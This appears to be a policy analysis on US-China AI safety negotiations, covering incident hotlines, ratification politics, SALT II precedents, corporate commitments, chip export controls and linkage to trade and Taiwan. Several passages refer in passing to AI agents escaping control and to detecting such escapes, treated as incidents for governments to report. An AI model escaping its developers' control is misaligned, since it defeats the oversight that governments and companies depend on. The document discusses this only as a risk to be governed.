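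The Center's claim that better alignment gives no country a lasting competitive advantage is only partly true. Training models on human feedback began largely as alignment research and then helped make chatbots commercially successful. Still, sharing a method for detecting an agent that is trying to escape probably gives away much less of an advantage than sharing a method for making agents more obedient.

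Chinese experts also support exchanges, with conditions. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarizes the views of Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who favors sharing evaluation methods and incident reports but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks the United States had defined alone. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua suggests that the two countries run the same accident scenario jointly or in parallel. A parallel exercise would be more cautious, since the two sides could compare conclusions without revealing how their emergency services work.

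### Stepping stone or substitute

The case for starting small is that negotiators need shared terms and habits of working together before they can write a treaty. Engineers who have spent a year classifying accidents will have a working definition of a serious one, and officials will know whom to call. The Center for American Progress, which wants the two countries to slow AI development, recommends an "AI red phone" as one of its opening steps. It also recommends a working group on slowing down and a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat", a phrase from a Chinese state television post about the talks.

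Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, has the opposite worry, that the two governments and the AI industry "chose ceremony over action" at the September summit. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, thinks a grand bargain may be too ambitious, but warns that focusing on what both sides can accept today could leave them with rules that the technology soon outgrows. Bessent's comments give the critics some support. Brown reported that he told Axios the administration wants "safe acceleration", and an alert channel is compatible with that aim.

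Past cases don't settle whether small steps lead to binding limits or prevent them. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents came out of the strategic arms talks, and the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement one day before the 1972 missile agreements. The small steps and the limits advanced together, probably because both governments already wanted a less dangerous relationship. But Washington and Beijing have added crisis lines for nearly thirty years without agreeing to limit any weapon. This shows that crisis lines don't lead to limits by themselves, but it isn't evidence that they prevented limits, since China had little interest in limiting its weapons anyway.

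How the two governments use the AI channel would be better evidence. A government that reports an accident it could have hidden is using the channel for more than show at summits. Alerts that continued during a crisis over Taiwan would be equally strong evidence. A year of meetings should also produce a written definition of a serious incident and, later, a common test that companies in both countries run before releasing a model. If the meetings produce only dates for more meetings, or if officials start to cite the channel as a reason why limits are unnecessary, the critics will probably have been right.

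On September 8 Bessent said that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Washington could test that claim by asking Chinese officials outright whether they would consider ways to slow development in response to a genuine security threat, as the Center for American Progress recommends. They might well refuse, or agree only in exchange for chips. But if the dialogue goes on for a year and nobody asks, it will be hard to argue that either government is using it to prepare for limits.

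## Who can speak for each country and make a commitment last

If American officials asked whether China would consider slowing down, the answer would be useful only from someone who could commit the Chinese government. Beijing would want the same assurance about the Americans. Each side also needs enough support at home for a commitment to outlast the people who made it. Woodrow Wilson had the authority to negotiate the Treaty of Versailles in person in 1919 but could not get it through the Senate, so the United States never joined the League of Nations he had championed.

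### Bargaining at two tables

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, compared international negotiation to a game played at two tables. A leader must deal with foreign counterparts at one table and with legislators, agencies and interest groups at the other, and a sensible move at one may be ruinous at the other.

Putnam calls the set of deals that would win approval at home a country's win-set. Two governments can agree only on a deal that is in both win-sets. Suppose Washington and Beijing are negotiating how many data-center inspections a year each must accept. China's leaders would approve up to 10, and a majority of the Senate would approve any deal with at least 6, so any number from 6 to 10 would work. But a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, and the extra senators may insist on at least 8. American negotiators can then truthfully say that 6 would never pass, and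 they will probably get more inspections. If those senators insist on at least 12, no deal is possible.

American negotiators have often used this kind of argument. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the secretary of state warned Panama several times that a treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. But a small win-set also makes a country a risky partner. A government may make a promise in good faith and then fail to get it approved, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. The other side may not be able to distinguish this from cheating, and a government that wants to cheat can blame its legislature.

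Ratification in Putnam's sense includes any approval or cooperation a deal needs, whether or not anyone votes. For example, Japan's military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. An AI agreement could fail if an army, a ministry or a few companies refused to carry it out.

### What an American president can promise

Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, describes the main forms that American commitments take.

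| Form | Who must approve it | Example | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | Limits on missile defenses, 1972 | George W. Bush announced withdrawal in 2001 |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and both houses of Congress | Freeze on offensive missiles, 1972 | It expired in 1977 |
| Executive agreement | The president | Paris climate agreement, 2015 | Trump left, Joe Biden rejoined, Trump left again |
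| Political commitment | The president | Nuclear deal with Iran, 2015 | Trump abandoned it in 2018 |

The first three kinds of agreement bind the United States under international law, but many need a further law before American courts can enforce them. A president could therefore promise China a cap on AI training without having the legal power to stop an American company's training run.

A federal statute, reproduced in GovInfo's *Policy formulation*, also bars the president and other officials from using existing laws to limit American forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". Such limits require a treaty or new legislation. It is unclear whether a civilian AI model counts as an armament, but opponents of a training cap could argue that it does.

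Approval by both houses may be easier to win than a treaty vote, although senators usually need 60 votes to end debate on a bill. Congress removed this obstacle for trade deals in 1974. It had failed to approve part of an earlier trade agreement, which gave foreign governments reason to doubt American promises, so it passed a law guaranteeing future deals a yes-or-no vote. Congress could pass a similar law for an AI agreement before talks begin, which would give Beijing some confidence that senators wouldn't rewrite the text or leave it in a committee.

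Political commitments get much less scrutiny. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department has to send Congress the significant ones each month. The senior member of either party on either chamber's foreign affairs committee can demand others. In April 2025, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to ask for the government's arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the department later supplied the text. But the law exempts commitments made under the authority of the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, so an understanding on military AI might not have to be reported. The Cato Institute (2026) also points out that telling Congress about a deal is different from getting its consent.

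### SALT II

Jimmy Carter made a second strategic arms treaty, SALT II, a central aim of American foreign policy, but the Senate never voted on it. Carter's predecessor, Gerald Ford, had settled the outline with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, at Vladivostok in 1974. Each side could have up to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. In March 1977 Carter publicly announced new proposals, including one for far deeper cuts, before sending them to Moscow. *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (Oyos, 1996) recounts that Soviet leaders resented this attempt to discard years of work and rejected all the proposals. The treaty that Carter and Brezhnev signed on June 18, 1979 closely resembled the Vladivostok outline.

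Opponents in Washington, including Senator Henry Jackson and the former arms negotiator Paul Nitze, argued that the treaty let the Soviet Union improve its missiles in ways the United States could not reliably detect. The White House promised more spending on conventional forces, partly to win the military's support. *The Ratification Premium* examines how presidents with a dovish reputation use such side payments to win over other politicians and officials.

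Guidry (1979) reported in *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd* that in late October the treaty got past what looked like its last major obstacle in the Foreign Relations Committee. Robert Byrd, the majority leader, was inclined to support it and expected a vote that year. But a tax bill fell behind schedule, and the Armed Services Committee wanted time to study military spending. According to *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year*, Byrd then thought a final vote would be delayed until 1980. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December, and on January 3 Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate.

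It isn't clear that Carter lost the treaty because of the invasion. Oyos thinks ratification had already become too close to call. Edward Rowny, a general who had represented the military at the talks and then opposed the treaty, said in an oral history (the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny*) that it had about 55 votes and had been "dead in the water for several months". Moscow had contributed to the delay by postponing the signing summit for three or four months to show its displeasure at American recognition of China. Without that postponement, the Senate might have voted before the invasion, though Carter might still have lost.

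Both governments observed the SALT II treaty even though it was never ratified. Ronald Reagan had called it "fatally flawed" in the 1980 campaign, but announced in December 1985 that the United States would keep to it after it was due to expire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires*. Reagan dropped this policy in May 1986, nearly seven years after the signing. Satellites had let each side monitor the other, and each could build more weapons if the other did. An unratified AI agreement might survive for similar reasons, but a president could also end it with an announcement.

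Ratification would not give Beijing much more protection against withdrawal by a later president. In January 2026 Trump withdrew from the United Nations climate convention, which the Senate had approved unanimously in 1992. Nevitt and Patel (2026) explain in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* that courts have repeatedly declined to rule on whether presidents need permission to leave a treaty. Congress could forbid withdrawal or require advance notice, but when it required four months' notice for another treaty in 2019, the Justice Department called this an interference with presidential power. Nevitt and Patel think a later president could probably rejoin the climate convention without another vote, because the Senate's 1992 approval still stands. American membership could therefore change with each new president.

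### Who speaks for Washington

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the dialogue with China and has Trump's confidence, but other departments hold most of the relevant powers. The Commerce Department controls chip exports and houses CAISI, the government's AI testing body. The Pentagon decides how the armed forces use AI. The law would require consultation with the secretary of state before Bessent could sign a binding agreement. Bessent can raise almost any issue with China, but he could deliver very little unless Trump settled disputes between departments.

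Trump's position is unclear. At the Shenzhen summit, he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His objection leaves some room for an agreement with China alone, since that wouldn't be global regulation. David Sacks, an influential adviser to Trump on AI, more consistently opposes new rules for the industry.

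The administration's actions have been stricter than its statements. The Center for American Progress describes a secret system in which the government effectively decides when American companies may release their most advanced models. OpenAI, for example, agreed to a controlled release of one model. The system exempts Chinese open models, so American developers face more federal restrictions in their own market than their Chinese competitors. The system shows that Trump will accept limits on companies in some circumstances, but Beijing can't tell from a secret system what the United States requires.

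The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections affects a treaty less than other routes to an agreement, because Trump already needed Democratic votes to reach two-thirds of the Senate. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will have more influence over budgets, hearings and any law needed to carry out an agreement. Many want stricter rules for AI companies, which could help. But they may not want to give Trump a diplomatic success, and both parties distrust China. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips to adversaries, according to Lawfare, although the White House's AI czar criticized it.

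A Republican president may still have an easier time selling an agreement with China than a Democrat. Nixon's reputation as an anticommunist gave him some protection against the charge of being soft on Beijing. Conservatives are already making the case for an agreement. In May, Cole Salvador of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argued in *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (2026) that technical verification could replace trust and that Trump might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize.

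Salvador also cites a poll in which 77 percent supported and 9 percent opposed an agreement between Trump and Beijing "making sure terrorists can't use AI to launch cyberattacks or build biological weapons". In the same poll, 83 percent were concerned that foreign adversaries, terrorists, criminals or hostile governments could use advanced AI to seriously harm Americans. The article doesn't name the pollster or give the sample size, and it quotes only part of the question about the agreement.

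The wording probably raised support because the part quoted mentioned a popular goal but no concessions, such as letting Chinese inspectors into American data centers or delaying an American model. Naming Trump may also have raised support among Republicans and lowered it among Democrats. In 1979, polls generally found much stronger support for limiting nuclear weapons in principle than for SALT II itself. The poll is good evidence that Americans don't object to dealing with China over AI, but it is of little use for predicting whether they would support a particular treaty.

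### Who decides in Beijing

Xi Jinping leads the Communist Party, the state and the armed forces, so he is the right person for an American president to get a personal commitment from. But he can't work out the details alone, and the officials who would do that are spread across several organizations.

| Organization | Its part in an AI agreement |
|---|---|
| Politburo Standing Committee and the party commissions that Xi and other leaders chair | Decide whether to accept a limit |
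| Foreign ministry | Negotiates the text and manages treaty procedure |
| Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator | Registers public AI services and enforces rules on them |
| National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency | Plans computing infrastructure and promised new AI legislation in November |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Oversees research programs and research ethics |
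| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Writes industrial standards |
| Central Military Commission | Commands the armed forces |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Represents Chinese safety research abroad, without regulatory powers |

The China AI Safety and Development Association began work in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It links existing institutions such as Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. Its scientists could help design a joint test but could not order a company to take it.

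Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who led the Chinese side in New York, sits on the Politburo and can take a proposal to the top leaders. But his main responsibilities are economic, and the military answers to the party through the Central Military Commission, not to the cabinet. An American negotiator seeking a promise about military AI would need to know that the commission had approved it. Xi has removed several of China's most senior generals since 2023, which may make officers more obedient but also makes it harder to know who can speak for them.

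China's 1990 law on treaty procedure sets out how an agreement becomes binding. The foreign ministry, alone or with another ministry, proposes negotiations and submits a draft to the State Council, China's cabinet. Political treaties and any agreement that conflicts with Chinese law need ratification by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature. Lesser agreements may need only the cabinet's approval, and ministries can conclude some within their own fields. A hotline agreement could probably follow one of these simpler procedures, while a limit on AI training would almost certainly need ratification by the Standing Committee.

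China's legislature very rarely defies the Communist Party, so the decisive argument over a treaty takes place before China signs it, and foreigners can't observe that argument. Soviet diplomats could read in American newspapers how many senators opposed SALT II, but American diplomats would know much less about whether China's security services opposed an AI treaty.

Neither an American nor a Chinese signature guarantees ratification. Both countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and China has never ratified it. China may have been waiting for the United States to ratify first, in which case American domestic politics also prevented Chinese ratification.

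Because China has no competitive elections, its commitments are less likely to change every four years. But it also has no opposition party or independent court to object if the leadership changes its mind. In 1984 China signed a binding treaty with Britain that promised to preserve Hong Kong's way of life for fifty years after 1997. In 2017 China's foreign ministry said the treaty was a historical document that no longer had practical significance. Britain disagreed but could not enforce the treaty.

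### The companies whose cooperation an agreement needs

Private companies build nearly all the most advanced American models, and companies do much of the work in China too. They know what is feasible to test, and they can lobby against a limit or look for loopholes in it. An agreement would be much harder to pass and enforce without their consent, though it isn't legally necessary.

Many people inside the American companies want limits. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Signatures later passed 1,300, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which did not specify how pacing would work. Both companies paused training of new models after the hacking incidents they disclosed in July, but largely resumed after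 strengthening their safeguards. Anthropic said it would welcome a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", which suggests the companies might accept a rule that also held back their competitors.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his plan a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

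Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that established companies were trying to shape regulation to suit themselves. That is a reasonable worry, because a large company can afford evaluators more easily than a new one. But the waiting period would fall on the companies furthest ahead, so self-interest can't easily explain the whole plan.

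The waiting period could also become one side of a bargain with China. If only American companies observed it, one wait would use up two to three months of the eight-month lead that CAISI measured. If Chinese companies had to wait as well, the United States would lose much less of its lead.

For now, the companies have made voluntary promises under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with Trump on September 29. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. If the auditors are independent and publish their findings, American officials will be able to show them to Beijing. But the companies can abandon these promises,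 and a later president can stop asking for them.

Chinese developers have made similar promises. In May 2024, Zhipu, now Z.AI, signed commitments announced at an AI summit in Seoul, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies agreed to define what level of risk is intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, made their own pledges on safety testing and transparency. These texts would give negotiators some common language, but each company decides for itself how much risk is intolerable.

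### Rules at home or an agreement first

Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster said in a post that if the United States wanted to discuss rules, it must first prove that those rules worked on its own companies. This was partly a debating point against Anthropic, but it is also a good argument, because a government can't reliably keep a promise that depends on companies unless it can make them cooperate.

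The proposed incident channel shows the difficulty, because it would depend on companies reporting their own accidents. No US federal law imposes a general duty to do so. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and within 15 days otherwise, which is long enough for an agent to do a lot of damage. China's main rules on generative AI also leave a gap, because they cover services offered to the public and exempt systems that a company develops only for internal use, while an agent is most likely to escape when a company is still testing it.

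The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that equal laws would still produce unequal compliance, because American courts and officials would enforce a treaty at home while the Communist Party would make sure that its own members ignored it. The Party's power over Chinese companies supports only part of this argument. Beijing could order a company to cheat, but it can also make one obey quickly when it wants to. A Chinese law would therefore be useful evidence that officials had worked out how to apply a limit, but Washington would still need to verify compliance.

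Governments have often made an international commitment before passing the domestic law to carry it out. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998, and American companies made their required declarations about three years late. The law let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from taking samples out of the country. The agreement did lead to domestic rules, but they came late and weakened inspection, even though the main chemical industry association had supported the treaty.

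Putnam's central example, the 1978 Bonn summit, is more encouraging. Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to world levels. A powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy the other countries were asking for, but lacked the support to achieve it alone. The agreement gave these officials a stronger argument at home, and the governments kept nearly all their promises.

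Amodei and the employees who signed the letter are now a similar minority in the American AI debate. They want rules that the administration has resisted, partly on the ground that China would not slow down. Beijing says American companies should go first. So that neither government waits for the other, they could draft the agreement and the domestic laws together, and have the agreement take effect only when both countries' laws are in force. This would suit a duty to report escaped AI agents, since the American law could be short and the companies would lose little by obeying it.

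## Keeping AI risk talks apart from chips, trade and Taiwan

Two governments with willing negotiators and domestic laws ready could still lose an AI agreement because of a dispute over another issue. Under linkage, a government makes progress on one issue depend on another. Under insulation, the opposite approach, both sides keep one set of talks going whatever happens elsewhere.

### What linkage adds and what it costs

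Linking two issues can make a deal possible when neither could be settled alone. Suppose a limit on Chinese AI models would leave China 4 units worse off and the United States 10 units better off. China would refuse it. Suppose also that selling China better chips would leave the United States 6 units worse off and China 7 units better off. The United States would refuse that. A deal combining the two would leave the United States 4 units better off and China 3 units better off.

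Each issue linked to the AI risk talks gives them another way to fail. If each of five disputes independently has a one-in-ten chance of halting the talks in a given year, the talks have only a 59 percent chance of lasting the year. A government may also suspend talks because the other side values them, so showing too much interest can be a mistake.

American presidents have linked arms talks with Moscow to other disputes, sometimes by choice and sometimes because events forced them to. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 kept Lyndon Johnson from holding arms talks that year. Early in 1969, Richard Nixon told officials that progress on arms should be tied to progress on Vietnam and the Middle East. Moscow gave little help on Vietnam, and Nixon opened the arms talks that November anyway.

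### The nuclear talks that China suspended

On November 6, 2023, nine days before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, American and Chinese officials held their first nuclear arms-control talks in nearly five years. Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, and Sun Xiaobo, who headed the arms-control department of China's foreign ministry, led the delegations in Washington. The Americans wanted China to be more open about its growing arsenal. They also suggested practical steps to reduce the risk of war, then waited months for a substantive reply.

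On July 17, 2024, China's foreign ministry announced that it had suspended discussions on a second round of arms control talks. It blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, which Beijing considers part of China. A month earlier, Washington had approved selling the island about $360 million worth of drones and missiles. The State Department replied that China was following Russia's example by refusing to discuss arms control while other parts of the relationship were bad.

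Taiwan was probably not the only reason China suspended the talks. China had shown little interest in a second round, so it gave up little by suspending them. It also continued the nuclear diplomacy it preferred. That same month it proposed that the nuclear powers promise each other not to use nuclear weapons first, which was already Chinese policy. In September it notified Washington before test-firing a long-range missile into the Pacific, and in November Xi agreed to the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

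An arms sale to Taiwan does not always stop talks. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved a package worth about $11 billion, roughly thirty times the size of the June 2024 package. China imposed sanctions on American defense companies, but Trump still visited Beijing the following May. Beijing seems to decide case by case which talks to call off.

After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cut off military contacts and suspended cooperation on drugs, crime and climate change. The climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November, but senior military contacts didn't resume for another year. Both governments had called climate change a shared danger, so describing AI the same way won't protect the AI talks.

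The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, New START, expired in February 2026, and Trump wants a replacement that includes China. On November 19 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for it and did not mention negotiations on cuts. Trump spoke of reducing the number of nuclear weapons, while Xi called for their complete elimination, according to Meduza's *Xi Jinping calls for total elimination of nuclear weapons* (2026). Xi's goal has no deadline, so it requires nothing of China for now.

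China has long argued that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals must cut first. The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, and those of the United States and Russia at more than 5,000 each. The American arsenal is therefore about eight times the size of China's, which is close to the American lead in AI computing power. Beijing could easily make the same argument about chips, and ask the United States to give up some of its computing power before China accepts any limit.

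### Chips, copying and the trade truce

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but its policy has changed often. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, then allowed them again in July. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, describes as nearly six times as powerful as the H20. The US government would take 25 percent of the revenue.

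The Commerce Department reviews each H200 sale separately. According to BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*, the buyer must show adequate security procedures, and an independent tester in the United States must check the chips before export. Sales linked to military, intelligence or surveillance programs get stricter scrutiny. FDD mentions reports that Chinese authorities would limit purchases.

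Chinese companies could also rent computing power they weren't allowed to buy. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in Biden's White House, said in Mallaby's 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* that the Chinese developer DeepSeek could legally have trained its newest model entirely on computers rented from Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips they rent in other countries' data centers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule that requires chip exporters and data centers to investigate who owns or controls their customers. Exporters also need licenses to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil,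 where the department sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with sales under way have 90 days, until mid-February, to get the licenses.

American companies also accuse Chinese competitors of copying their models by distillation. In early 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this. The accusation matters for chip policy because a developer that learns from another company's model needs less computing power. McGuire sees this as a reason to tighten the other restrictions. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, warns in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* that publicly attributing China's progress to "illicit extraction" will make technical talks on safety harder. If the accusations are true, no one can expect Washington to ignore them, but it could pursue them in court or in trade talks.

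The trade truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan in October 2025 already links technology to trade. Washington lowered some tariffs and suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to many more Chinese companies. Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths, the metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and promised to buy American soybeans. The truce was due to expire on November 10, 2026. ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports that Bessent announced an extension to January 10, 2027, in September. He said China was keeping its promise on soybeans but falling short on other farm goods.

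### The "chips for safety" trade

Under a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease its controls on advanced chips, and China would promise stronger safety measures for its AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks Washington should reject such a deal, as it did in 2024. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations who supported the chip controls in 2023, told The Wire China in May that the deal was worth considering. He imagines both governments reviewing powerful models before release, much as regulators review medicines, and stopping companies from publishing the weights of dangerous ones. He would lift the controls only if China gave something in return.

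For the trade to work, China has to want the chips. Its companies clearly do. McGuire notes that leaders at DeepSeek and Alibaba have said a lack of computing power is holding them back. The government seems less eager, and its view matters more because it would sign the agreement. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes the absence of chip controls from the Beijing summit in May partly to China's push for self-sufficiency. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* finds that this push conflicts with American hopes of keeping China dependent on American technology.

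The United States must also lose less by lifting the chip controls than it gains from the safety measures. Mallaby thinks it would, because the controls have left China only about six months behind. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) also describes the controls as weakening, since smugglers evade them and researchers find ways to need fewer chips. If that is right, Washington should trade them away soon, while they still have some value. But it is hard to argue both that the controls barely hurt China and that China would concede a lot to remove them. In the example with invented numbers, China would refuse the deal if it gained only 3 units from the chips, because it would still lose 4 from the limit.

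McGuire expects the controls to hurt China more over time, as the best models come to need more computing power. McGuire estimates that Huawei's best chip is now about five times worse than Nvidia's and will be 17 times worse in two years. H200 sales alone might give China as much computing power in a year as its own factories produce. Chips are also scarce, so American companies can't buy the ones Nvidia sells to China. If McGuire is right, the chips are worth more to China, but the United States also gives up more by selling them.

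So the case for the trade depends mostly on the safety measures, and it is strongest for a measure that burdens China little and protects Americans a lot. But China might take such a measure without getting anything in return. This seems to be part of Singer's reasoning, which is that China now takes extreme risks seriously and has its own interest in managing them. MacCarthy and Schonander reject a trade involving chips for similar reasons, since they favor the kind of parallel safety work that Sheehan proposes.

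Mallaby suggests that Beijing might stop a powerful hacking model from circulating in China but let companies publish it abroad, where most of the damage would fall on other countries. China's self-interest would not prevent this, so Washington might have to offer something to stop it. On an eight-day visit to China, Mallaby found that researchers and executives raised AI safety without prompting, but the translator of his book cautioned that the Communist Party had little willingness to do anything but accelerate.

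Washington would also need to know whether China was keeping its promises. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor at Harvard, told Mallaby that a nuclear weapon is easy to recognize, but unacceptable uses of AI would be hard to define in a treaty. Mallaby's reply to the general charge that China can't be trusted is that Washington made deals with Khrushchev despite the missiles in Cuba. But those deals worked best where each side could check the other's compliance, so they support the trade only for measures that inspectors can verify.

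Finally, the United States can't take the chips back if China breaks its promises. It could reduce this risk by delivering them in yearly batches, but a better solution might be to rent China computing power in data centers outside China, which American officials could order shut off. McGuire mentions this advantage of renting over exporting, though not as part of a trade for safety commitments. Beijing would dislike depending on computing power that Washington could cut off, and the November rule makes such an arrangement harder. Beijing also has reason to doubt any American promise to keep controls loose, because US policy has changed so often and Congress is pressing for tighter rules.

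Singer is probably right that offering chips in exchange for safety commitments would be a bad opening move. It would encourage Beijing to demand concessions for precautions it may take anyway, and Washington has already agreed to sell the H200 for a share of the revenue. The trade would make more sense after the two governments had agreed on a verified limit on training. If neither country could train the most dangerous models, extra chips in China would be less of a threat, although China could still use them to run military systems.

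### Would China accept limits while the controls remain?

China objected to the chip controls at the Geneva talks in 2024. Two years later it agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel with the controls still in place, and Xi met Trump three days after the November rule came out. Beijing can therefore talk about AI while objecting to the controls. It might well accept a binding duty to warn of escaped AI agents while the controls remain, because such a duty would not restrict Chinese development.

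A limit on training is harder to separate from chip export controls. With the controls in place, Beijing would be promising not to catch up while Washington was still trying to stop it from doing so. Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China, according to Jewish World Review. McGuire says Chinese officials see arms control as something the United States used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. McGuire was defending a decision not to seek China's cooperation in 2022, but the claim is plausible.

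Washington could reduce this suspicion without selling any chips by promising not to use anything it learns in the AI talks to design export controls or choose companies for sanctions. Otherwise, a Chinese laboratory that reported an accident might be blacklisted, and Chinese officials would stop sending reports. The promise would be hard to verify because American officials can't forget what they have heard, but Beijing could judge it by whether sanctions followed its reports. In return, Beijing could promise not to use American reports against American companies in China.

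Washington could go further and offer to freeze the chip controls at their current level while the two sides negotiate a limit. McGuire would oppose this because Washington could not close any new gaps during the talks. Congress would also have to refrain from tightening the controls. But a freeze would concede less than removing the controls, and it would show whether chips are what stops China from accepting a limit.

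### Economic officials or a separate track

Leaving the AI talks to the trade negotiators, Bessent and He Lifeng, has helped those talks so far because the two men meet often and neither wants to spoil a summit.

But trade can also crowd AI out. Before the Shenzhen summit, American officials said the talks would focus on carrying out the trade agreement (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says deals on farm goods are easier than deals on AI or chips, so both sides may start with those to show results (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The Board of Trade, which the leaders created in May, held its first meeting on November 13, while the AI dialogue has had no publicly known separate session since New York.

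The AI talks would also be in danger if the truce collapsed in January. The two governments would then be imposing tariffs on each other, and either Bessent or He might withhold a meeting on AI to pressure the other. Even without a collapse, a negotiator who can't get a concession on soybeans might be tempted to seek one in the AI talks instead.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose a technical exchange that would leave export controls to other officials. McGuire, who wants tighter controls, also wants to keep them out of the AI talks. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, a student essay, suggests using an international standards committee where engineers from both countries already draft rules for AI. The engineers could agree on how to measure a dangerous ability before their governments decided what to do about it. China would be less likely to walk out of a committee with many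 other members, but such committees work slowly and can't bind governments.

A separate track does not guarantee that AI talks would survive a crisis, however. The nuclear talks of 2023 had their own specialist delegations, and China still suspended them in July 2024. A month later it hosted US Treasury officials in Shanghai for financial talks. China kept only the talks it valued, so separating AI from trade could make the AI talks easier to drop. The American and Soviet navies held annual safety reviews through worse crises than the one in 2024, but both navies wanted the reviews.

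The two governments could instead divide the work. Bessent and He would remain responsible for the dialogue and take its results to their presidents, while a technical group defined what counts as a serious incident and tested the alert channel. The group would have its own calendar, and both sides would agree in writing to keep the channel open during any dispute, including one over Taiwan. China might still break that promise, but it would have to do so openly. The best time to set up the group is before January 10, while neither side is looking for something to suspend.
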